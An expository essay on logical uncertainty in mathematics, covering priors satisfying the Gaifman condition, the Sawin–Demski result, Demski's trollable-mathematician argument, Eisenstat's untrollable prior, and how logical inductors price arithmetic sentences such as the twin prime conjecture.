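The chance that a false generalisation passes its first N checks, s(N) in the earlier formula for checked cases, therefore falls to zero as N grows. Any credence that starts above 0 then rises towards 1 as the generalisation's cases pass. If it starts at p = 0.01, it reaches 0.99 when s(N) has fallen to about 0.0001.

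*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) proves that priors of this kind exist and learn in the limit. The paper uses higher-order logic, which can quantify over all properties and functions as well as objects. Roughly, one can build such a prior for arithmetic by listing every sentence that is true in some structure where each object has a name, and choosing one such structure for each sentence. The first structure gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the structures in which it is true. No program can carry out this construction, because no program can determine which sentences belong on the list.

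The condition resembles *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their probabilities. Hutter and colleagues note that some people see little need for this rule because experience is always finite. They reply that it is usually easier to prove results about the limit first and improve on them later.

The Gaifman condition's conflict with the *strong Cournot principle* seems harder to dismiss. This principle, named after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires a credence above 0 for every sentence that is true in at least one model, so that an agent doesn't rule anything out too early. One such sentence combines a few basic axioms of arithmetic with "Peano arithmetic leads to a contradiction". It has a non-standard model, so the principle requires a positive credence. The Gaifman condition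 requires 0, because the basic axioms prove that each particular list of sentences is not a proof of a contradiction.

Hutter and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker version of the principle. Hahn's third requirement is a quantitative version of the strong principle, under which a sentence of ℓ bits should have a credence of at least 2^(−ℓ) unless logic rules it out. An agent that accepts Peano arithmetic can't satisfy this requirement and also be certain of every true Π1 sentence.

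### A prior that knows all of arithmetic

In July 2013, Laurent's *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013) drew a mailing list's attention to Hutter's work. Demski replied that he and others at a MIRI workshop that month had discussed the Gaifman condition and decided it was probably a bad idea. His argument is easiest to follow with twin primes as an example.

Suppose the twin prime conjecture is true. For any given n, a finite search finds a pair of twin primes above n, so an agent that accepts basic arithmetic is certain that such a pair exists. The Gaifman condition then makes the agent certain that such a pair exists above every n, which is the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, "no pair lies above n" is a true Π1 sentence for some n. The condition makes the agent certain of that sentence, and therefore certain that the conjecture is false.

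The same reasoning applies to sentences with three alternations of "every" and "some", then four, and so on. The agent therefore has credence 1 in every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 in every false one, which leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic to model. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no algorithm can compute it, even in the limit.

Hutter answered that he meant the prior to model induction, not uncertainty about true but unprovable sentences. Someone unsure of 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the Peano axioms as general hypotheses and the results of particular sums as data, and their credence in the axioms will then approach 1. Like Solomonoff's M, the prior was a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. He conceded that it was "much 'worse'" than M in terms of computability, but he knew of no other way to get generalisation right.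 He wanted approximations to satisfy the Gaifman condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest.

I think this is a fair defence of the prior as a theory of learning, but it doesn't help much in deciding what credence to give an open conjecture today. A program can make guesses that converge to M's values, but no program can do this for Hutter's prior for all of arithmetic, even with access to the answers to the halting problem.

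### Requiring certainty only for Π1 sentences

Demski had proposed changing his own prior to meet a more modest condition of this kind. At the workshop, Will Sawin showed that even restricted versions of the Gaifman condition have bad consequences. According to the abstract of Sawin and Demski's report, which MIRI released in 2014, certainty about true Π1 sentences, together with "some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low credences in some short true Π2 sentences.

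The following proof needs only a small part of coherence. Let P_k(φ) be the guess that a program makes at stage k about the credence in φ, and suppose that these guesses approach a final value P(φ). Assume also that

- every true Π1 sentence has a final credence of 1, and
- any sentence that a true Π1 sentence refutes has a final credence of 0.

For a coherent agent, the second assumption follows from the first.

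Every false Π2 sentence then has credence 0, because a true Π1 sentence refutes it, just as "no twin primes lie above n" would refute the twin prime conjecture. Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a credence of at least 0.1. The guesses would eventually stay above 0.05 for each true sentence and below 0.05 for each false one. An observer could then use the guesses to sort the true Π2 sentences from the false ones in the limit, without ever knowing when the sorting was finished.

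No program can sort them even in this weak sense, whatever the threshold. To see why, use the same kind of self-reference as in the program D, which did the opposite of what the sorter expected, and write a sentence S about the agent's guesses:

S: for every n from 1 upwards, there is a k greater than n such that P_k(S) < 1/n

Since a program computes the guesses, S is a Π2 sentence. There are two possibilities:

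- Suppose S is false. Then for some n, the guess about S stays at 1/n or above at every stage after n. That is a true Π1 sentence and it refutes S, so the final credence in S is 0. But guesses that stay at 1/n or above can't approach 0.
- So S is true. For every n, the guess about S falls below 1/n at some stage after n. The guesses settle on a single value, and that value can only be 0.

The agent ends up with a credence of exactly 0 in a true sentence, which is slightly worse than "arbitrarily low". S is also short, because it only has to contain a fixed part and the program that makes the guesses.

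If the agent's credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it is certain that S is false, meaning that there is some n after which the guess never falls below 1/n. But for each particular n, it eventually finds a guess below 1/n, so its credence that the claim holds for that n is 0. This is the same mistake as accepting every case of φ while denying φ, but in sentences with one more "every" or "some".

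### Why a coherent agent can't even come close

MIRI's abstract does not specify which coherence properties the report assumes. For a fully coherent agent, a similar argument gives a stronger result. We keep a running verdict on a sentence G, based on the agent's guesses about it. The verdict starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the guess rises above 2/3, and changes back when the guess falls below 1/3. The guesses settle, so the verdict changes only finitely many times. We now take G to be the sentence "the verdict on G is eventually 'no' and stays 'no'".

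- If the verdict is "no" at every stage from K onwards, that fact is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies G. An agent that gave this Π1 sentence a credence above 2/3 would have to give G at least as much, and the verdict would change to "yes".
- If the verdict is "yes" at every stage from K onwards, that fact is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies "not G". An agent that gave it a credence above 2/3 would have to give G less than 1/3, and the verdict would change to "no".

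Either way, the agent has a credence of at most 2/3 in a true Π1 sentence. With enough possible verdicts instead of two, the same method produces true Π1 sentences in which the agent's credence is as low as we like.

So no coherent agent whose credences are computable in the limit becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence, and the same holds if we require only 99 per cent credence instead of certainty. Sawin and Demski's conclusion can therefore apply only to agents that are partly coherent. The gullible program from the start of this section is such an agent if it gives a credence of 0 to every sentence that isn't Π1. It then meets both assumptions of the proof, but it disbelieves every true sentence of any other form.

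It isn't clear whether Sawin and Demski were the first to find their result. In the discussion of *some miri workshop stuff*, a commenter asked whether it was a special case of a theorem that Gaifman and Marc Snir had published in 1982. Alex Mennen, who had looked at the paper, thought "probably not". Another participant agreed but hadn't read enough of it to be confident. A further comment doubted the connection because Gaifman and Snir's credences assign probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one in a language that can express arithmetic, which makes them undefinable by Tarski's theorem, while Sawin's result is about credences that a program can approach.

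### Is the twin prime conjecture at risk?

The theorem doesn't show that an agent certain of all true Π1 sentences is likely to disbelieve the twin prime conjecture if it is true. The conjecture is a Π2 sentence, but the sentence S in the proof is about the agent's own guesses, and nothing connects it to primes. MIRI's abstract doesn't mention twin primes, so the argument about them here is an application of the theorem, not part of it.

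The conjecture follows from a stronger claim:

for every n from 7 onwards, a twin prime pair lies between n and 2n

For n = 7 the pair is 11 and 13. The claim fails at n = 6, because 13 is greater than 12. Like the earlier version with 10n, the claim is a Π1 sentence. If it is true, an agent that is certain of all true Π1 sentences is certain of it, and if the agent also respects the implication from the claim to the twin prime conjecture, its credence in the conjecture is 1.

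The claim is easy to check over a large range because one pair covers many values of n. The pair 137 and 139 lies between n and 2n for every n from 70 to 136, and about 60 well-chosen pairs are enough to verify the claim up to 10^18. Hardy and Littlewood's formula predicts about 7.5 × 10^14 pairs between 10^18 and 2 × 10^18, and the predicted number between n and 2n keeps growing with n. If the pairs are spread as randomly as in the model, the longest stretch without one near 10^18 should be roughly 54,000 numbers, far shorter than the stretch of about 10^18 needed to make the claim false there.

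Anyone who believes the twin prime conjecture because of this model should therefore be almost as confident of the stronger claim. Even if that claim were false, a claim with the bounds "between n and 2^n" would serve just as well. The pairs would have to thin out extremely fast for the conjecture to be true and every Π1 claim of this kind to be false.

The same implication is useful to a coherent agent that isn't certain of all true Π1 sentences. Its credence in the conjecture must be at least as high as its credence in the stronger claim, so evidence that makes it confident of the stronger claim will also make it confident of the conjecture.

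### What to give up

An agent could give up convergence. For example, it could set its credence in the twin prime conjecture to 1 whenever it finds a new pair and halve it after every thousand numbers without one. The credence would go to 0 if there are finitely many pairs and return to 1 infinitely often if there are infinitely many. Near 10^18, however, the average distance between pairs is about 1,300, and during the longest stretches without a pair the credence would fall below one in a quadrillion. Such swings make the credence useless for pricing bets, and halving it less often would only postpone them, because the average distance grows without limit.

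Giving up part of coherence, by letting the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1, doesn't solve the problem. The argument about G only requires that they don't add up to more than 1, and that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it. There is still some case for the weaker rule, because a bet on a Π2 sentence may never pay out, so the usual bookmaker's argument gives less reason to make the two credences add up to 1.

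Marcello Herreshoff suggested at the workshop that Demski's process could draw only Π1 sentences. Starting from Peano arithmetic, the process would eventually reject every false Π1 sentence and keep every true one. The credence in any other sentence would be the probability that the kept sentences prove it. More complicated sentences might have neither a proof nor a refutation, which would leave a gap between the two credences. This version would keep certainty about true Π1 sentences, but no program could approach the resulting credences. The negation of a Π2 sentence would have a credence of 1 if the negation was true and 0 if it was false, so a program that approached these values would separate true Π2 sentences from false ones in the limit, which no program can do.

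The remaining option is to give up certainty about some true Π1 sentences, as with Demski's original prior. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because an agent can be right about individual cases without being certain of the generalisation. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives the example of the sentences "Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of length up to n". Under a condition proposed there, the credence in the nth sentence approaches 1 as n grows. A reply below the post points out that the credence in the generalisation may still stay below 1 by a fixed amount. Most decisions depend only on finite claims, as when an engineer relies on Goldbach's conjecture for numbers of up to 100 digits.

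An agent can therefore be certain of the Peano axioms and still assign a credence of only 1/2 to their consistency. Its designers can add the consistency claim as another axiom, but the same problem then arises for the consistency of the enlarged list, and no program can list all the true Π1 sentences that would have to be added. Logical inductors also retain some permanent doubt of this kind, and I think accepting it is the most reasonable choice for an agent that has to use its credences.

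## Can the order of proofs keep an agent's beliefs from settling?

An agent with permanent doubts about some true generalisations could still be useful if its credences settled. In 2016 Demski proved that the credences of a broad class of agents need not settle. These agents have credences that a program can compute, and they condition on each theorem as somebody proves it. Whoever picks the order of the theorems can make such an agent's credence in many open sentences rise and fall forever, even though every theorem is true. Demski, who posted the result as *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, calls this person a troll.

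### Treating a proof as evidence

*Naturalistic Logical Updates*, an earlier post by Demski, explains why an agent might want to learn mathematics by conditioning. In its example, a reliable predictor commits to a rule before computing the millionth binary digit of π, then tells the agent that it has computed the digit. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is 1, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0.

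Being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, to an agent that doesn't know the digit. An agent that has proved the digit is 0, and considers only possibilities that fit the proof, refuses to pay. The first agent therefore has a reason not to learn the proof, since it would then refuse too.

Demski wanted to avoid this by giving the agent a single prior that includes no knowledge of logic. The agent would judge its plans by this prior and treat each proof as evidence. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* describes the simplest such prior, which gives every statement an independent credence of 1/2. Under that prior, learning whether one statement is true does not change the credence of the others.

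A *naturalistic logical update* treats a proof from an outside source just like a proof from the agent's own theorem prover. The agent conditions on the sentence "x is provable" instead of adopting x as an axiom, and its new credences must be consistent with x. For example, after conditioning on "it is provable that exactly one of A, B and C is true", its credences in A, B and C must add up to 1.

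Demski built a computable prior with this property by changing the consistency test in his random process. The new test, which a program can always finish, covers "and", "or" and "not" together with some laws about provability, including "whatever is provable is true". He left open whether the agent's credences would converge as it saw more proofs.

### One push down and one push up

The problem is easiest to see in a version due mainly to Garrabrant, where the agent conditions on the theorem itself. Let x be the twin prime conjecture, to which the agent gives a credence of 0.9. Let t be a theorem whose proof the agent hasn't seen, and to which it gives a credence of 0.4 whether or not x is true.

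The troll now shows the agent a proof of "x implies t". Logicians count an implication as false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so any statement implies a theorem. The agent's credence of 0.9 in x was the sum of 0.36 for "x and t" and 0.54 for "x and not t". The proof rules out "x and not t" but doesn't affect the 0.1 assigned to "not x", so the credence in x falls to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.1), or about 0.78.

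To push the credence in x back up, the troll picks another theorem u, which the agent believes with probability 0.3, and proves "not x implies u". This cuts the agent's credence in "not x" by 70 per cent, from 0.22 to 0.065. Rescaling then raises the credence in x to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.065), or about 0.92.

Neither proof has anything to do with twin primes. The first push worked because the troll proved "x implies t" and withheld the stronger fact t. If it had also shown the agent t, the credence in x would have returned to 0.9. But the troll can show t later and use a different theorem for the next push.

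### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

For any sentence x with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2, given x. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have a credence above 1/2, and every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then use the agent's credences to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

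Proving "x implies t" therefore at least halves the odds of x:

P(x and t) / P(not x) ≤ ½ · P(x) / P(not x)

The argument assumes that the agent's credences respect "and", "or" and "not" and that no theorem has a credence of 0. Both assumptions still hold after the update, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the trick. Halving the odds ten times takes a credence of 0.9 below 0.01, and then doubling them twenty times takes it above 0.999. If x is independent of the axioms, this can go on forever, because x will never be proved or disproved.

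Under naturalistic updates, the agent conditions on "'x implies t' is provable", and the troll targets the sentence "x is not refutable". The agent must consider this sentence at least as probable as x, so driving its probability down forces x's down too. This version applies only to sentences that the agent thinks might be provable and might be refutable, but Demski shows that for some independent sentences the agent never rules out either possibility. The troll can insert its own theorems into any list of proofs. At stage n, it takes the first n such sentences, halves the odds of each at least n times, and then doubles them at least n times.

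### How much does the troll need to know?

It may not matter much if an agent can't make up its mind about independent sentences. But the troll can also manipulate its credence in a sentence that somebody will later refute. Suppose an agent that hasn't seen Cole's factors has a credence of 0.2 in "2^67 − 1 is prime". If the troll doubles the odds ten times, the credence rises to 0.996. The agent will then pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 only if the number is prime, and is therefore worthless, even though every theorem the agent relied on is true.

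An agent that learns that x implies something doubtful is often right to lower its credence in x. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. The proof uses the axiom of choice, so learning of the theorem may reasonably make someone less sure of the axiom.

The agent goes wrong by ignoring how the troll selects its theorems. Someone at MIRI compared this to a pit of coloured balls, where a person who sees only blue balls should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random. An agent that expected the troll to show it evidence against x would have less reason to change its mind. Demski didn't yet know how to model this.

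It might seem reassuring that the troll has to compute the agent's credences to find a suitable t. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, posted in May 2016, Demski showed that it doesn't. The troll can simply go through all the theorems y1, y2, y3 and so on, in any order, and prove that x implies each of them. After n proofs, the odds of x are

P(x and y1 and ... and yn) / P(not x)

These odds fall to 0, because computable credences can't give a positive probability to all the theorems of Peano arithmetic being true together. If they did, the agent could condition on enough theorems to raise the joint probability of the rest above 3/4. Each theorem would then have a credence above 3/4, and a program could again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

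So the credence in x goes to 0 even if the agent has far more computing power than the troll and the troll follows a completely predictable order. To make the credence swing up and down, the troll only has to watch the credence the agent announces and switch to "not x implies ..." when it gets low enough.

The agent is safe if its own theorem prover always finds t first, provided that it doesn't change its search order in response to the troll. This gave Demski little comfort because he was mainly worried that an agent might mislead itself, and he used the troll to represent a bad order in the agent's own search. At the time, nobody knew whether any order of proofs would make the credences converge.

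### A prior over what the agent will see

Sam Eisenstat found a way around the problem, and Demski described the solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. Eisenstat's prior is the variant of Demski's that requires only *propositional consistency*, meaning no contradictions in the use of "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list of kept sentences as a prediction of what the agent will see, in order. When somebody proves t at step n, the agent conditions on "the nth sentence is t", not just on t.

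After each proof, the credence in x is the probability that the process, continuing from that point, will keep x. Suppose the troll has just proved "x implies t". This proof can affect whether the process keeps x only if the process draws t or "not t" before it settles x.

For example, suppose the only sentences are x, t and their negations, all equally likely to be drawn. The credence in x starts at 1/2. After a proof of "x implies t", drawing "not t" first rules out x, so the credence in x falls to 3/8. If t and its negation are each 1,000 times less likely to be drawn than x, it falls only to 0.4998. An agent that started with independent credences of 1/2 in x and t and conditioned on the truth of "x implies t" would fall to 1/3, however rare t was. Since the weights of all sentences add up to 1, Eisenstat's troll can find only a limited number of theorems common enough to have much effect.

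The process may also draw x itself next, so the credence in x can't fall below the weight of x until somebody refutes x. For the same reason, the credence can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not x" until somebody proves x.

The credence does converge, although these limits don't yet show it. To see why, suppose x and "not x" each have a weight of 0.001, and the agent never sees a proof or refutation of x. Some finite set of sentences contains both of them and leaves out sentences with a total weight of less than 0.00001. Whatever the agent has seen so far, the chance that the process draws one of the omitted sentences before it settles x is below 1 per cent.

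The sentences in the finite set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, and proofs can rule out each combination only once. After the last exclusion, further proofs can affect x only through the omitted sentences, which can move its credence by only about a percentage point. The same argument works for any smaller margin if the set is large enough, so the credence converges.

The limit of an agent's credences depends on which sentences the agent eventually sees, not on their order. If the agent eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its credences converge to a coherent assignment that gives all those theorems credence 1.

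### What Eisenstat's prior gives up

The limits on each credence are weak for all but a few sentences. No more than 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and a sentence with a weight of 2^(−100) has a lower limit of about 10^(−30), which is too low to protect it in practice. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version, objected that a troll could still cause wide swings in the credences of all but finitely many sentences. Convergence means that the wide swings in any one sentence's credence must end, but the agent can't tell when.

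The agent also never learns that it is dealing with a troll. However many one-sided implications it has seen, it expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution, like a person who has seen a hundred blue balls in a row and still thinks the next one will be picked at random. A participant in the same discussion called this "a bit cheaty". The agent expects to see every sentence or its negation eventually. But if the twin prime conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic, an agent that sees only theorems of Peano arithmetic will never see the conjecture or its negation.

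*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (February 2018) points out that propositional consistency is too strict in one way, because it rules out uncertainty about long formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", even when checking them would take a computer an enormous amount of time. It is too lax in other ways, because the agent doesn't learn any further rules that the proofs follow, such as the rule that a certain slow program prints only true sentences.

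The post therefore adds randomly drawn programs that act as checkers. Each checker accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a known time limit. The process discards a checker that runs over time, rejects the proofs so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. When the remaining checkers disagree about the next sentence, the process picks a side at random, with odds set by the checkers' weights, and discards the checkers on the other side. A checker that enforces a rule the real proofs always follow should survive and gradually win out over the checkers that disagree with it.

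This proposal is a sketch, and an update to the post describes a flaw in it. A correct rule can lead the random process to reject both a sentence and its negation, and the process then discards the rule. The agent may therefore become nearly certain that a rule that has held for every proof so far will eventually fail.

Demski had meanwhile begun to doubt that the agent needed to condition on proofs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, he distinguishes two requirements he had previously conflated. An agent that makes plans for its future self needs to trust that self's credences, but it doesn't need to work out in advance what they will be after each proof, because they may depend on calculations it hasn't done yet. An agent can therefore approve of its future self's plans even if that self doesn't update by Bayes' rule. This allows for logical inductors, which don't learn by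 conditioning but whose credences converge whatever the order of the proofs.

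## How does logical induction assign probabilities?

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016, revised 2020) treats credences as prices in a market for mathematical sentences. A logical inductor is a program that computes these prices so that no fast betting program can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. For example, its credences can't swing up and down forever, because a simple program could make unlimited money from the swings. Coherence, learned frequencies and a minimum credence for short sentences follow from the same definition.

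### Theorems, prices and traders

The market runs in numbered steps called "days", each of which can take any amount of computing. Each day a *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover, adds finitely many sentences to a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and this price is the agent's credence in that sentence. If the price is 0.75, anyone can buy or sell for 75 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

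A *trader* is a program that writes buy and sell orders each day. Its computing time on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, including today's. A trader can make money without determining whether a sentence is true. For example, if a sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45, a trader can buy the sentence, sell the double negation and keep 5 cents whether the sentence is true or false.

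The orders must also change continuously as the prices change. Otherwise, there may be no price that balances them. For example, traders could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the nth sentence on a list is "this sentence's price on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

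*Reflective oracles* are another way to avoid such paradoxes. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random where any definite answer would be wrong. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which cites logical induction, combines these oracles with Solomonoff's approach.

### The criterion

We again use worlds, which assign true or false to each sentence, to value a trader's tickets before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world is possible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on that day's list true. In each possible world, the trader's cash and tickets have a definite total value.

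A trader *exploits* the prices if the set

{value of its holdings on day n in world W : n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and W is possible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits are a *logical inductor*.

For example, suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 100, the trader has spent less than $50 by then, and has lost all of it in the worst possible world. From day 100 on, every ticket is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader exploits the prices by gaining 50 cents a day forever.

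A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose φ and ψ are each independent of Peano arithmetic, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem. A trader that buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the theorem is on the list, at least ten of the tickets are worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. This gain counts under the criterion, even though an ordinary prediction market could never pay out on these tickets.

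The prices would fail the criterion only if a fast program could keep making profitable bets against them without end. A single well-informed bet doesn't count as exploitation, even though Cole could have sold someone a worthless ticket on "2^67 − 1 is prime" for 20 cents.

### How to compute the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving a program that produces one. On day n it does the following:

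1. List traders. The program can list every pair of a computer program and a polynomial, and stop each computer program when its polynomial time limit runs out. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader k may start trading on day k.
2. Cap their losses. For each whole number b, make a copy of trader k and scale down its orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any possible world.
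3. Pool the orders. Multiply the orders of each copy by 2^(−k−b) and add them all up. (Large budgets never restrict a trader on a given day, so the sum reduces to a finite one.)
4. Find prices at which the pool's trades today can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If the pool trades m sentences, a list of their prices is a point in an m-dimensional cube. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of tickets the pool would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. This rule maps the cube to itself, and it is continuous because the pool's trades vary continuously with the prices. By the theorem, the rule leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, the pool buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that already cost nothing,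 so its trades can't make money in any world.

Here is a small example with one sentence at price x and budgets large enough not to matter. Trader 1 orders 0.6 − x tickets and trader 2 orders 0.2 − x, where a negative order is a sale. Their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the pool orders

(0.6 − x)/2 + (0.2 − x)/4 = 0.35 − 0.75x

This is zero at a price of about 47 cents. There, trader 1's weighted purchases exactly match trader 2's weighted sales.

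The fixed point may include irrational prices, so the program searches lists of fractions until it finds one close enough. Since the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, it can never gain more than $1 in total.

Suppose that trader k exploits these prices. Its losses are bounded, so one of its copies has a budget b that never restricts it, and that copy makes unlimited gains. All the other copies together can cost the pool at most $2, because the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over every k and b is 2. The pool would therefore make unlimited gains too, which it can't. By the same arithmetic, trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

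### A far digit of π

In one example, the nth sentence in a list is "digit A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. For A, Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows faster than a tower of exponents. Each sentence is easy to write down, and Peano arithmetic will eventually prove or refute it.

Suppose the agent keeps pricing each new sentence at 6 cents. A trader can buy a ticket on one sentence, wait until the deductive process settles that sentence, and then buy another. If a tenth of these sentences are true, a thousand tickets cost $60 and pay about $100. Bad luck may cost the trader a limited amount at first, but in the long run the trader gains about 4 cents a ticket and so exploits the prices.

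If the agent's price is 15 cents instead, a trader that sells the tickets receives $150 for every thousand and pays out about $100. The same strategies work against any fixed gap, even if the price is that far from 10 cents only occasionally, as long as this happens infinitely often. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 0.1. Much later, when the deductive process reaches that digit, the price goes to 0 or 1.

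The trader must determine which of its tickets the theorems have settled, but a full check might take too long. It therefore checks for a limited time each day and may detect that a ticket is settled long after the theorems settle it. This delay only slows the trader down, since it can wait indefinitely.

The argument assumes that the sentences are *pseudorandom* with frequency 0.1. This means that whenever a polynomial-time program selects infinitely many sentences from the list, a tenth of its selections are true in the long run. The program may use the market's prices to choose, because traders can choose their purchases that way. Nobody has proved that the sentences about the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense. If the sentences about first digits in the Benford test are pseudorandom with frequency log10 2, their prices approach log10 2.

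A stronger version of the theorem covers lists on which the overall frequency never settles. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block says that the same far digit of π is even. After a block of a billion true sentences, at least nine tenths of all the sentences so far are true. After a false block ten times as long, most are false. An agent that priced them all at 50 cents would look badly calibrated on most days, yet it could hardly have done better. The stronger theorem uses only selections of sentences spread out enough for earlier answers to arrive before the next choice. It implies that the prices approach 50 cents if the far digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

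### Convergence and coherence

Suppose the price of the twin prime conjecture fell below 40 cents infinitely often and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one ticket when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents each round and never having more than 40 cents at risk. No logical inductor allows this, so the price must settle. Demski's troll can still move the price for a while by choosing the order of the proofs, but it can't stop the price from settling.

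Coherence in the limit follows from three similar arguments:

- If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem was on the list and then buy a ticket every day for a sure gain of 5 cents. So its price must approach 1.
- If the price of a refuted sentence settled above 0, a trader could gain by selling it every day. So its price must approach 0.
- Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 cents each, while "φ or ψ" settles at 50 cents. A trader can buy "φ or ψ", sell the other two and keep 10 cents, because the tickets cancel out in every world that is still possible. So the price of "φ or ψ" must approach the sum of the other two.

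Gaifman had shown that credences with these three properties are coherent. Demski's sampler also approaches coherent credences, but there is no guarantee about its credence in a theorem before it finds the proof.

### Credence before proof

Logical inductors do better on theorems that follow a pattern. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the program returns one of these values on input n. Its proof may take far longer than n days to appear, but the probability the inductor assigns to it on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

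A trader enforces this by buying one ticket on each day's new sentence if the price is below 95 cents, then collecting a dollar when the sentence is proved. Every sentence on the list is a theorem, so the trader never loses money on a ticket and could exploit the prices if they were below 95 cents infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to G. H. Hardy, who received results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan and, after checking enough of them, had reason to trust the next one.

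Prices also reflect relations between sentences whose truth is unknown. The agent may have no idea which of the three values the slow program returns on a large input n, but the prices of the three possibilities on day n will still add up to nearly 1, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling all three together. If the program always returns 0 whenever a second program reports an error, the price of "returns 0" will end up at least as high as the price of "reports an error". The general theorem covers every linear inequality of this kind that a polynomial-time program can list, as long as the coefficients stay bounded. This includes the relations that *Inductive Coherence* required, and many more.

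### Short sentences and the universal prior

If the axioms don't refute a sentence, its price can't fall to 0. A trader could start with $1 and buy one ticket when the price is below 1/2, a second when it is below 1/4, a third when it is below 1/8, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. If the price went to 0, the trader would own more and more tickets, and there would always be a possible world where each was worth $1. The same reasoning applied to the negation shows that if the axioms don't prove a sentence, its price can't rise to 1.

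A single trader can do this for all sentences at once. It divides its dollar among the programs that print a sentence and mark their own end, giving 2^(−length) or less to each. This leads to a lower bound on the limiting credence in any sentence φ that the axioms don't refute:

P(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−K(φ))

Here K(φ) is the length of the shortest such program for φ, and C is a positive constant, the same for every sentence. A sentence a million bits long still has a bound of C · 2^(−200) if a 200-bit program prints it. Infinite lists of axioms also keep some credence. For example, if set theory is consistent, the limiting credence that its first n axioms all hold stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is.

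Logical inductors can also learn from ordinary data. We can add new symbols b1, b2, b3, ... to the language, each standing for one bit of an observed sequence, and add no axioms about them. For every string x, the limiting credence P(x) that the sequence begins with x is then at least a constant times M(x), the probability of x under the universal prior. Roughly, a trader can divide a dollar among the possible strings in proportion to M. If the sequence begins with x, the stake grows to about M(x)/P(x) dollars, so P(x) can't be too small compared with M(x).

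The reverse is false, because M gives probability 0 to the sequences that encode a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. Otherwise a computer fed with coin tosses could produce such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this also causes a problem when M is conditioned on more and more axioms. M's probability that all of them are true goes to zero, so its conditional probabilities may not be well-behaved. A logical inductor avoids this problem, although no program can compute its limiting credences exactly.

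### The price of the twin prime conjecture

The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the twin prime conjecture approaches 1 if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture and 0 if it refutes it. Before a proof or refutation appears, the probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the theory of logical induction sets no date by which it must be close to the right answer.

If the conjecture is independent of the axioms, its probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. That value is a probability over all the models the axioms allow, including non-standard ones, so it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Logical inductors with different lists of traders may converge to different values.

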